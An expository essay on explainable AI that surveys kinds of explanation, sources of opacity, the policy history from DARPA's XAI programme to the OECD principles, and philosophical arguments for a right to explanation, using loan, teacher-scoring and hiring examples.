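# The Demand for Explainable AI: Its Policy, Its Philosophy and Its Justifications

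## What does it mean to ask that an AI system be explainable?

Explainable AI refers to both a research field and a demand. The field, often called XAI, develops methods for finding out why an AI system produced a given output. The demand is that the people who build or use such systems be able to explain their outputs, especially when those outputs help decide who gets a loan, a job, bail or medical treatment. Lawmakers, philosophers and computer scientists have made this demand since about 2016, but they have not all asked for the same thing.

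The demand for explainable AI is urgent because of how developers now make these systems. In an older kind of program, people wrote the rules. A bank's programmer could write an instruction to refuse anyone whose debts were too large for their income, and could later point to the line that caused a refusal. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) points out that developers who use machine learning choose the general form of a model, the procedure by which it learns and the data it learns from, but do not usually choose the values of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. Training sets those values and can find subtle patterns no programmer would have thought of, but it leaves the bank without a written rule to show the person it refused.

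Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications. Developers trained the model on past borrowers' income, age, address and debts, and on whether they repaid. A new applicant fills in the form, the model estimates her risk of default, and the bank refuses the loan. She asks why. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The bank is the decision-maker, which uses the system and is accountable for the result.

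The model estimated her risk of default, but the bank decided to refuse her. According to FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies technology in consumer finance, underwriting models usually sort applicants into tiers by their likelihood of default, and the lender then chooses which tiers to approve. Even a perfect explanation of the estimate would therefore leave out part of the reason she was refused. If the bank had recently decided to lend more cautiously, it could have refused her with the same estimate as applicants it approved last year, and no analysis of the model would show why.

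### Three things "why" can ask for

Her question is also ambiguous in a deeper way. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), distinguishes causal, intentional and normative explanations. A causal explanation tells what produced an outcome. An intentional explanation gives the reasons that moved an agent, the considerations the agent took to favour acting. A normative explanation gives the reasons that really do count in favour of the act. In Vredenburgh's example, Aruna fails to collect her friend Myisha from the airport because Aruna is ill. The illness explains the failure, but it is not a reason on which Aruna acted. (Whether intentional explanations are in the end a species of causal explanation is an old dispute, and Vredenburgh stays out of it.)

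For the refused applicant, a causal answer might be that her short credit history raised the estimate, and that a longer one would have put her in a tier the bank accepts. An intentional answer would be that the bank adopted the model to avoid lending to people who will not repay. That intention belongs to people at the bank, and it is doubtful that the model has any of its own. Bram Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, notes that many philosophers deny that current algorithms have an intentional level. A normative answer, or justification, would have to show that it is right to refuse people with short histories, perhaps because such histories do predict default and a loan that someone cannot repay harms the borrower too.

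The causal answer can differ completely from the justification. Zednik imagines a model that has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. Being born abroad would then be the true cause of a refusal but would not justify it. Conversely, a bank may have an impeccable lending policy on paper that had nothing to do with its model's estimate. Will Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) connects the two. If the bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, but something else drove the decision, it has not given her the justification for her refusal, even if the stated reason sounds sensible. Someone who wants a justification therefore usually needs some causal information too, if only to check that the stated reasons drove the decision.

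Vaassen uses a definition common in the philosophy of science, under which X causally explains Y if changing X, while leaving the other causes alone, goes with a change in Y or in the chance of Y. Knowing a cause in this sense doesn't require knowing the mechanism. A person can know that turning a knob raises the volume without knowing any electronics. This knowledge is also available in advance, so someone who has not yet applied can ask which factors would count. But the definition also allows true but useless explanations, such as "You received a refusal because you submitted an application."

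### One decision or the whole system

The applicant asks about her own case, but someone else might ask how the model treats applicants in general. Researchers call an explanation of a single output local and an explanation of the model's overall behaviour global, and neither can replace the other. Her credit history may have decided her case even though income matters far more across all applicants. A local explanation would then not show how much income matters overall, and a list of the most important factors overall would not tell her which one led to her rejection.

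Lenders need both local and global explanations. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), US lenders have to identify reliably what drives the prediction for one applicant and, separately, what drives predictions for particular groups, including minorities. Discrimination that is invisible in a single refusal can become clear across many. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports an interview study by Robert Hoffman and colleagues in which people also wanted both, and preferably global explanations that refer to particular cases.

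Vredenburgh adopts a finer division from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. It distinguishes knowing the high-level rules that relate a system's inputs to its outputs, knowing how the code carries out those rules, and knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular input. Someone who knows a bank's lending criteria but has never seen its software has roughly the first kind of knowledge without the other two.

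An explanation can also be about the organisation that runs the system. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, separates "outcome-based" explanations, which clarify a particular decision, from "process-based" ones, which show that an organisation designed and governed its system properly. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation, covering the rationale of a decision, who is responsible for it, the data behind it, fairness, safety and performance, and wider impact. This is a broad use of the word "explanation", since the bank could send the applicant a full account of its testing procedures and she would still not know why it refused her.

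### Who is asking

Zednik uses a similar loan case, taken from Richard Tomsett and colleagues, to show how much the right explanation depends on the audience. The teller who types in the application needs to know what to enter, down to the format for a date of birth, and what the system will output. The loan officer has to interpret the estimate and judge whether to rely on it. To help with this, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a toolkit of explanation methods, suggests showing the officer similar applicants whom the bank approved. The regulator wants to know whether the model has learned to penalise foreign birth. If it has, the engineer who must remove that pattern needs to find the parameters or internal representations that encode it.

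Of these people, only the engineer needs to look inside the model. The applicant and the regulator are asking about features of the world, such as incomes and birthplaces, and have little use for the variables that represent them. For Zednik, making a system transparent to them means "looking out" at the environment in which it learned and operates. The familiar image of opening a black box is therefore misleading for most people who want an explanation.

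Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, tried to serve several audiences using a real dataset on home-equity credit lines. Lenders got scores of how much each factor contributed to a prediction, regulators got a stress test of the model under extreme scenarios, and data scientists got a few short rules summarising the data. Applicants got counterfactual explanations, which state a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. The method found these for 99% of the people in the test data, with constraints built in to keep the suggested changes practical. That figure measures how often the method could find a change that would satisfy the model, not whether real borrowers could make the change or would repay their loans afterwards. Davis and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

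Audiences also differ in what they want the explanation to achieve. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), managers use explanations partly to justify a system's outputs to customers. A customer may want one to dispute the output. Even the applicant has two aims. She may want recourse, the ability to get a better decision next time by changing something, which requires knowing what to change. Or she may want to contest the refusal, to demand on good grounds that the bank revoke it, and then she needs to know what the bank got wrong. If the model used someone else's debts, for example, advice to reduce her own would not help her.

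For this reason, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) finds lists of user groups too coarse and instead sorts needs by the questions people ask: how the system works overall, why it did not give a different result, how to get that result, and how well it performs. Hoffman's interviews support this approach, since people took on the viewpoints of roles other than their own. For example, a loan officer facing an angry customer needs answers to the applicant's questions as well as the officer's own.

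### Opacity and its sources

A system is opaque to a person who is not in a position to explain its outputs, so the same system can be opaque to one person and not to another. Zednik takes this idea from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who in 2009 called a system opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik reads these as the elements one could cite in explaining what the system does. Taken literally, the requirement to know all of them makes almost any system opaque to almost everybody. Vaassen's definition is more workable. It makes a system opaque to people to the extent that they cannot grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes, so opacity comes in degrees.

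Fleisher, following a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell, traces opacity to three sources. One is secrecy. Companies keep code and models as trade secrets, and Vaassen adds that institutions sometimes fail to mention that they use an AI system at all. Secrecy can keep information from the decision-maker as well as the decision subject. *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements, cites a UK survey in which half of the financial firms that responded only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models.

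Another source of opacity is lack of expertise. Most loan applicants cannot understand even a simple statistical model. The last source is complexity. The developers of a large neural network know how its units work, how they connect and how the training went, but even they cannot say what each part contributes to the result.

Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy, and a plain-language account can make up for missing expertise if somebody understands the system well enough to write one. Neither does much about complexity, so publishing the algorithm often disappoints. If the bank gave the applicant every line of code and every parameter, the system would no longer be secret, but its complexity or her lack of expertise would still keep her from understanding it.

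### Explainable, interpretable, transparent

Writers use the field's main terms inconsistently. Fleisher finds at least three uses of "transparency". Some writers mean the absence of opacity, others reserve the word for models simple enough to follow directly, and perhaps most mean that the code and the development process are open to the public. "Interpretability" usually describes simple models, such as a decision tree that a person can follow from one yes-or-no question to the next, though researchers tend to recognize it by intuition rather than by a definition. "Explainability" sometimes means the same thing as "interpretability", but more often it refers to post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a model's output after the model has produced it.

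Official usage is also inconsistent. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that explainability concerns why a model produced an output and interpretability how it arrived there, but they acknowledge that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the terms the other way round. US banking regulators define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development defines it as enabling the people affected to understand how an outcome came about. A bank could therefore meet the regulators' definition with a technical file that doesn't meet the OECD's because the people affected can't understand it.

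Fleisher proposes defining all three words in terms of understanding. A model is interpretable, or equivalently transparent, to a person who can understand it well enough. It is explainable to a person if it comes with a method whose output puts that person in a position to understand why the system made its decision. For Fleisher, understanding means grasping an explanation, which involves accepting it and being able to use the causal information it contains. The applicant understands why she was refused if she can work out, say, what would have happened had her debts been smaller. Merely feeling that she understands is not enough. Understanding also comes in degrees and is compatible with some falsehood. For example, students learn something real about why objects fall from Newton's theory, even though it is not strictly true.

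The proposal gives the field a test it can apply, but it has drawbacks. If "transparent" and "interpretable" mean the same thing, we have no word for a bank that publishes everything about its system to people who can't understand any of it. And on a strict reading, a scorecard simple enough for the applicant to work through herself would be interpretable but not explainable, because no added method comes with it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues hold, more naturally, that interpretable models are explainable. It seems better to keep Fleisher's emphasis on what a particular audience can understand but define the terms differently. Transparency is then the availability of information about a system, including its purpose, data and performance. Explainability is the degree to which a given audience can get a true and understandable account of why the system produced an output, so a bank can be transparent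 about a model it cannot explain.

### How strong is the demand?

People who agree that AI should be explainable may still disagree about what follows when it is not. At its weakest, explainability is a design goal. Engineers want to understand their models because it helps them find faults, and they trade this off against speed or accuracy. Explainability carries more weight as an ethical principle. Vaassen cites a 2018 survey by Luciano Floridi and colleagues in which every text referred to the need to understand AI decision-making and hold it to account. Such a principle is fairly easy to agree on because it does not settle who owes what to whom.

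A duty on decision-makers can specify what must be explained and to whom. In the United States, as Davis and colleagues note, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires lenders to be able to disclose up to four key factors that hurt a rejected consumer's credit score. Other duties are owed to a supervisor. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities. A bank may be able to satisfy a supervisor with documents that the applicant never sees.

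An individual right to an explanation lets the applicant herself demand one from the bank. Vredenburgh, who argues for such a right, insists that it be a claim right, which obliges the bank to answer. If it were only a liberty, the applicant could ask but the bank could ignore her.

The strictest demand for explainability makes explanation a condition of use. A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, took this position in 2018. It held that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless the system can generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, and it accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. Ministers objected in the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the use of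 AI in medicine and so deny patients part of their care. The health department preferred to work around the problem with counterfactuals and accounts of how much weight each input carried. The committee's recommendation did not define "full and satisfactory", so it is unclear whether a hospital that could offer only counterfactuals could use a deep learning system for diagnosis straight away or would have to wait.

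## Who has called for explainable AI, and how did the call become policy?

The movement for explainable AI was about three years old when the House of Lords committee made its demand in 2018. Critics of secret scoring, a US defence agency, technology executives and the drafters of ethics charters had already begun asking for AI systems that people could understand. They had different systems and audiences in mind, and the charters later grouped their requests under one principle.

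### Secret scores and military tools

Some of the earliest complaints were about secrecy. The law professor Frank Pasquale published *The Black Box Society* in 2015. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, by the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019), draws on it for cases in which an algorithm contributes to someone's low credit score, place on a police watch list or longer prison sentence, and nobody tells them what counted against them. In 2016 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote about algorithms she called "weapons of math destruction". According to Vaassen, she identified them by their opacity, the damage they do and their scale. These complaints apply to hand-written rules as well as machine learning, since a company can keep either secret.

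In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk almost twice as often as their white counterparts. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), a review of 200 guidelines, lists this among the events that may have prompted the many AI ethics documents that followed. The journalists reached their finding by comparing outcomes across groups, which did not require an explanation of any single score.

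The US military had a more practical interest. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from May 2017 to 2021. Gunning's briefing slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), listed the questions a user would want to ask an AI system, including why it had not done something else, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error.

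In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha describe the users DARPA had in mind. One is an intelligence analyst who has to decide which recommendations to pursue from a system that searches huge amounts of data. Such systems often raise false alarms. Another is someone who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and needs to know how it makes decisions in order to judge when to use it again. DARPA wanted these people to trust their systems "appropriately", so a good explanation might well lead the analyst to ignore a recommendation. The programme was for users like the analyst, not for the people whose activity the system flagged.

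DARPA funded eleven teams to build explainable systems and another to study the psychology of explanation. Some techniques altered deep learning models to learn features people could recognise. Others used simpler or causal models, or experimented on a finished black box to infer an approximate model of it. DARPA held that the value of an explanation depends on how much it helps a person, which no automatic score can measure. DARPA therefore planned to compare people who received full explanations with people who received partial ones or none, and with people using an ordinary system without explanations. The researchers would measure how satisfied users were, how well they could predict the system's behaviour and how well they did their task. Comparing these measures could reveal explanations that people liked but that did not help them.

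Engineers had worked on explanation long before this. Early AI systems reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them. According to Gunning and Aha, these traces did not meet users' needs, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

### How the charters made it a principle

Meanwhile, companies and campaign groups were publishing their own principles, several of which Robbins collects. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for "intelligible machines" in 2016. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked that people be able to find out why an AI system had caused harm, and that any system involved in a judicial decision provide an explanation that a competent human authority could audit. The Public Voice, a project of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, went further in 2018, claiming that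 every individual has a right to know the factors, logic and techniques behind an AI decision about them. Google promised only "relevant explanations" that year.

In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) tried to unify this material by comparing six documents containing 47 principles. They found that most of these fitted the four principles of bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The four did not cover the call, found in all six documents, to understand AI systems and hold them to account, so Floridi and colleagues added a fifth principle, explicability. It combines intelligibility, an answer to "how does it work?", with accountability, an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?"

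Their case for a fifth principle starts with the roles of doctor and patient. With AI, the same person may be like the doctor in one setting, where they use a system, and like the patient in another, where they are subject to its decisions. Meanwhile, a small fraction of humanity designs technology that changes everyone else's lives. People therefore need some understanding of AI before they can apply the other four principles to it. They need to know what a system does to tell whether it does good or harm, and how it would act in their place to delegate a choice to it sensibly. To hold someone responsible for a bad outcome, they need some idea of why it happened.

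This synthesis smooths over differences among the documents it draws on. The Future of Life Institute had written of "transparency", a European Commission advisory group of "accountability" and the Lords committee of "intelligibility". Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee meeting another. A bank could take full responsibility for a wrongful refusal and compensate the applicant, even if nobody could explain what its model had done.

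The European Commission's expert group on AI adopted the new term "explicability" in its 2019 guidelines. *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe* lists the group's four principles as respect for human autonomy, fairness, explicability and prevention of harm, so explicability in effect replaced beneficence. The group also set seven requirements that were more practical, including transparency. Vaassen reports that transparency meant, among other things, that people can understand and trace an AI system's decisions.

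The OECD adopted more cautiously worded AI principles in the same year and revised them in 2024. Under the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, those who build and run AI systems should provide "meaningful information" that suits the context and the state of the art, partly so that people can challenge outcomes. But the OECD asks for plain information about the sources of a system's data only "where feasible and useful", which leaves companies some room not to provide it. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation also pairs transparency with explainability. By then the EU had a binding data protection law, though lawyers dispute whether it contains a right to an explanation.

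Several reviews have counted how often the idea appears in such documents. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good* reports that in 2019 Jobin and colleagues found references to transparency in 73 of 84 guidelines, more than for any other principle. Corrêa and colleagues cite two smaller reviews, in which Fjeld and colleagues found transparency or explainability in 94% of 36 documents and Hagendorff found transparency in 68% of 21. In Corrêa and colleagues' own sample of 200, transparency was not among the ten most cited principles in 2014 but was dominant by 2018, the year in which 61 of the documents appeared.

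The counts are less impressive than they look. *Worldwide AI Ethics* covers mostly European and North American documents, with only 11 from China and one from India, and about 98% of the documents are guidance with no legal force. The category is also very broad. According to *Concepts of Ethics and Their Application to AI*, Jobin and colleagues' "transparency" includes explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure, among other things, so a guideline counts whether its drafters wanted source code published or a plain letter sent to each refused applicant.

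Corrêa and colleagues also suggest, slightly cynically, that transparency rose partly because researchers already had some techniques for interpreting models. On this view, it is easier to show concern about a problem one has some idea how to solve than about, say, the future of labour rights.

Specialists do not always put explanation first. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a 2025 review of 673 studies, found that more of them discussed inclusiveness and equity in depth (333) than transparency, explainability and intelligibility (304).

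### One word, several purposes

The groups that adopted the principle wanted different things from it. In Corrêa and colleagues' sample, governments wrote most often about transparency, which appeared in 89.5% of their documents, while companies wrote most often about reliability and non-governmental organisations about fairness. Groups like the Public Voice see explanations as a way to expose unfair decisions and hold somebody to account. DARPA wanted tools that its analysts could use well. Developers of large AI models now study the insides of their own systems partly to find faults.

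Companies also need people to accept their products. ITI (2022), a technology trade association, told lawmakers that users should be able to understand and challenge decisions that may harm their fundamental rights. It also asked that transparency requirements match the level of risk and exclude sensitive intellectual property and source code, which a campaigner who suspects a hidden bias might want to see.

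These purposes can conflict even when nobody is hiding anything. A reassuring explanation may help a bank win customers but make those customers less likely to notice a mistake. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* that because people use "transparency" loosely, policymakers make vague demands and practitioners offer solutions that may not address the original worry.

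### Is the principle misdirected?

Robbins thinks the whole principle is aimed at the wrong thing. When his daughter hits her brother, he demands an explanation. When she suddenly starts to dance and can't say why, he doesn't mind. The need for an explanation comes from what she did, and in particular from the harm, so it would be silly to conclude that children must be "explicable". In the same way, he argues, refusing someone a loan calls for an explanation whether a person or a machine does it, but a move in the board game Go does not.

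Requiring all AI to be explicable would therefore rule out useful systems for no good reason. One of Robbins's examples is software that flags suspicious card payments. The bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment, so the customer makes the final decision and mainly needs the software to be accurate. Another system monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins argues that it cannot do harm, because at worst it misses a case that the operator would have missed anyway. But an operator might come to rely on the system and stop listening for the signs, as he partly concedes in a footnote. Even then, the operator would need a warning about when the system tends to fail, which an explanation of each output might not provide.

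Robbins is right that the stakes of a decision create the need to explain it. Many drafters already limit their demands to decisions with significant effects, as the Lords committee did. Robbins replies that a principle limited in this way is no longer about AI. That is true in a sense, but the principle can still be useful. A bank may have the same duty to explain refusals whether it employs a loan officer or a model, but it can ask the officer for reasons afterwards, whereas it may have to make sure a model's decisions can be explained before it buys the system.

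Robbins also makes a more ambitious argument, which he calls a catch-22. Suppose a model refuses a loan because the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most residents have dark skin. A reviewer who sees this explanation can reject the decision, but only because they already know that height and skin colour are unacceptable reasons and that a low ratio of debt to savings is an acceptable one. And if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can write those into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. Even when a model discovers something new, such as an eye colour that indicates a disease, doctors can test the discovery and add it to the hand-written rules. Robbins concludes that people should not use machine learning for any decision that requires an explanation.

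But knowing which considerations are acceptable is different from knowing how to combine them. A lender may be sure that income, debts and repayment history are fair to consider but not know how to rate someone with a high income and an erratic repayment history. Machine learning can find a combination that predicts default, and an explanation can then help a reviewer check that the model has not used an address as a stand-in for race. The reviewer can recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones, but will catch a forbidden reason more easily than an acceptable one given too much weight. Hand-written rules may not give Robbins all he wants either, given how little the traces of early AI systems helped their users.

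### A duty that other reasons can override

In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Hyundeuk Cheon defends a weaker form of the principle. Cheon proposes a duty to make machine learning systems explicable when people use them in morally significant situations. The duty is prima facie, meaning that it holds unless good reasons override it. The principles of bioethics usually work this way too. Greater accuracy in medical diagnosis, the need for speed in an emergency, or the privacy of job applicants might override the duty. Developers bear it most directly, but they share it with the organisations that commission a system and the regulators that oversee it.

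This answers the case of a hospital with an accurate but opaque system more clearly than the Lords committee did. The hospital could use the system, but would have to justify doing without explanations. Cheon adds that such a trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept or consent to it, which could be hard to arrange for emergency patients. He leaves open how to settle conflicts between duties in general. If accuracy nearly always outweighs explanation in medicine, the duty to explain may rarely make a difference there.

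Cheon also disagrees with Robbins about who should receive the explanation. Robbins thinks its purpose is to keep a human in control of the decision, so it should go to the loan officer or doctor who uses the system. He doubts that a refused loan applicant could judge whether her debts were too high for her income. Cheon accepts that an explanation may not be enough for her to judge this, but argues that she may still need one. For Cheon, the purpose of explicability is both to let decision-makers choose for themselves whether to follow a system's advice and to let decision subjects trust the system with good reason.

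The second purpose depends on what trust requires. People reasonably take pills whose mechanism nobody understands, because tests have shown them safe and effective. Cheon argues that a loan decision is different, because applicants expect a fair process as well as a competent one and cannot tell whether an opaque process was fair. The COMPAS case complicates this argument, since the journalists found evidence of unfairness without seeing how the program worked. But an individual applicant could not learn from comparing outcomes across groups whether the bank had used the wrong person's debts.

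Cheon treats explainability as a means to autonomy and warranted trust, so his argument also counts against valuing it for its own sake. Floridi and colleagues describe explicability as "enabling the other principles", although they list it beside them. Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi had earlier called transparency a "proethical condition", something that can help or hinder ethical practice without being an ethical principle. If a bank sent every refused applicant a list of factors she could neither check nor act on, the explanations would give her no better reason to trust it.

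## Does a person need explanations to run their own life?

In the late 2000s Washington, D.C. began scoring its public school teachers with a system called IMPACT. Only 8% of the city's eighth graders were at grade level in maths, and officials wanted to find and dismiss ineffective teachers. According to *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021), the district fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and the lowest-scoring 5% in 2011. A large part of each score came from a value-added model, a statistical method meant to isolate one teacher's contribution to pupils' annual test results.

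The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher who had watched the district fire her colleagues, asked officials how they could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation". Cheon holds that explanations matter as a means to autonomy, a person's ability to shape their own life according to their own values. Defending that view requires showing what an explanation would have let Bax and her colleagues do that they could not do without one.

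### From an interest to a right

Vredenburgh takes up Bax's question in *The Right to Explanation* and gives the most developed answer to it. She takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that rights limit what institutions may do at their own discretion. Such limits are a burden, so anyone who proposes one has to defend it. For a right to explanation, this means showing that:

1. many people share an interest that matters a great deal;
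2. something threatens that interest;
3. explanations protect it better than the alternatives would; and
4. the cost is tolerable, in the sense that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement, including the institutions that have to do the explaining.

The interest is informed self-advocacy, which Vredenburgh describes as a cluster of abilities. People need to represent their interests to those who make the rules, since they usually know those interests best. They need to plan around the rules, for example by getting the right qualifications for a job years ahead. They also need to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning depends on this accountability, because it makes little sense to spend years training as a teacher if a data-entry error could end your career and you couldn't correct it.

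Vredenburgh argues that people's interest in having these abilities becomes weighty in hierarchical institutions they cannot realistically avoid, because the institution can coerce them, as a court can, or distributes something too important to go without, such as credit. Those at the top of a hierarchy have wide discretion and may know little about the people their rules affect. Her example of what can go wrong is Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what law he is accused of breaking, so he could not have obeyed it and cannot show that he did. Punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to avoid it by following the rules, and a competition for jobs is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to find out what the job requires. These points apply to opaque human bureaucracies as well as to AI systems.

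The third condition is harder to meet, because evidence of wrongdoing might serve people just as well as an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest rating, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and learning his score was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and would not recognise a red score as a sign of discrimination unless somebody told them what the score stood for and why the employer thought it relevant.

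But Behm's father had no explanation either. He did have legal knowledge, so the case might show that people need a lawyer more than an explanation. Vredenburgh's own proposal is partly in line with this.

### What Vredenburgh would have institutions explain

Vredenburgh thinks that, for representation and accountability, people need to know the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. US government agencies already publish their reasons when they invite comments on a proposed regulation. If the Federal Communications Commission had asked in 2017 whether internet providers should treat all data equally, without giving reasons, most people would not have known how to respond.

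To plan, people need to know the rule and, in general, what tends to produce the results it rewards. A bank, for example, would say which measure of debt it uses, and borrowers would learn what usually helps people repay. This population-level explanation covers the causes of repayment among borrowers in general, not how the model scored a particular applicant.

These explanations have to be both true and understandable, and Vredenburgh recognizes that these requirements can conflict. An accurate explanation of a complex system may be too difficult for anyone but an expert, while a simple one may leave out whatever mattered. Tailoring an explanation to each person would help, but institutions would have to collect far more data and document every decision in minute detail. She proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free expert help in using it.

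Welfare caseworkers have long helped claimants understand decisions about their benefits. When Indiana automated part of its welfare system, a state senator complained that people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" could no longer call anyone to find out which signature or document was missing. An expert who sees many such notices can also spot patterns that a single claimant could not.

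Knowing the general rule a system follows can help people challenge its decisions. The Australian government used software to detect overpaid benefits that spread each person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, so the software credited them with income in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing, and then sent them debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their debts were wrong without any details of how the software had processed their own case.

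That rule was simple, though, and the rule itself was mistaken. For a complex model, Vredenburgh would accept an approximation. Researchers can build a simpler model with explicit rules and check how often its answers match the original's on new cases. The institution would then make decisions with the complex model and explain them with the simple one. This would probably work well for a teacher with an ordinary record. But a teacher whose score resulted from a quirk that the simple model omits would receive a false explanation, and she may be the one with the most reason to complain.

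Vredenburgh concedes that some systems are too complex for this to work, and she distinguishes between them by what they distribute. When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or controls things people are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. She would allow more abstract explanations when people compete for benefits, provided the competitors are equally well placed. Losing a job looks like a harm, which suggests that the D.C. schools should have explained IMPACT or stopped using it. However, she leaves open how far the right to explanation extends into employment.

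### Planning around a system that works well

IMPACT had many faults besides opacity, so it is hard to tell how much of the objection to it is about explanation. Vaassen avoids this problem by imagining GOV-1, a system with no other faults. It selects candidates for every government job from a questionnaire, and no team of people or other algorithm chooses better. It is unbiased, the public trusts it, the government is accountable for its mistakes, and rejected applicants can have a non-AI process reconsider them. But nobody can tell how it weighs applicants' answers.

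A student who hopes to work for the government therefore doesn't know whether to study abroad or concentrate on her grades. Perhaps she should not have given up her role in the student union to take an extra maths course. She also can't sensibly weigh this career against raising a family or learning the sitar, because she has no idea what the career would require of her.

Vaassen argues that people learn from causal explanations what they could change to get a different outcome, so those who face an opaque system don't know how to affect its decisions. When those decisions are life-changing, this ignorance undermines their autonomy, by which he means their ability to shape their lives through deliberate action. He adds that it also makes them less responsible for the result, since someone who doesn't know how to qualify succeeds or fails partly by luck. The argument applies even if the system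 is unbiased and never makes a mistake.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a related argument from 2020 by Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, who consider recourse a fundamental good for people who carry out long-term plans. Such people need society to be regular enough to plan around, understandable, and open to correction. For example, someone may need a loan to buy a house, and want the house so that their family can live nearer to work. If they can't find out how to get the loan, they may lose the rest of the plan too. Knowing how to get it lets them achieve these things on purpose instead of by accident.

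An explanation does not always give a person recourse. If GOV-1 favors younger candidates, a rejected applicant can do nothing with the news that she would have succeeded if she were three years younger, except perhaps decide not to apply again. Even a changeable factor can be hard to act on. Huang and Grote cite work by Karimi and colleagues, who point out that a counterfactual states what would have to be different but not how to change it, and often ignores how one factor affects another, as income affects savings. The rules also have to stay the same long enough for the person to act on the explanation. If the government retrained GOV-1 every year, a student who had spent three years following its explanation might find it out of date.

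People may also act on an explanation too literally. Vaassen accepts that if GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs and students find out, they will join only to raise their scores, and membership will stop being a sign of skill. Vredenburgh hopes to avoid this by telling people what really causes good outcomes, so that they learn to argue well instead of joining a club. But a student who learned to argue at home would still lose marks with GOV-1. Vredenburgh would therefore disclose the rule as well, which brings back some of the incentive to game it.

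### Consent and reasonable endorsement

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from permission instead of planning. Someone who applies for a credit card or joins a social network agrees to let a company process her data. On their analysis, she agrees to a particular action under a particular explanation of it, so informed consent already includes a right to some explanation beforehand. The difficulty is that a company using machine learning often cannot say in advance which data the system will end up using or what it will infer. They argue from two premises:

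1. Consent to such unpredictable uses is incomplete unless the company gives people an assurance that they can trust it.
2. A company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is unique in helping to provide that assurance.

Kim and Routledge conclude that a right to explanations after the fact helps to complete informed consent in a way nothing else does. One of its two forms is a right to a remedial explanation, which people can demand when a system has harmed or wronged them. Jamie Hansson and her husband both applied for an Apple Card in 2019, and he received a credit limit twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge argue that she needed an explanation of what had happened to know what to put right and who should do it, and that a genuine apology includes such an explanation.

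People who have suffered no harm can still ask for an updating explanation of how a company has been using their data. Suppose a patient lets a surgeon remove tissue. If researchers later want to use it, she should be told and be able to refuse. Similarly, users need fresh evidence from time to time to decide whether to keep trusting the company.

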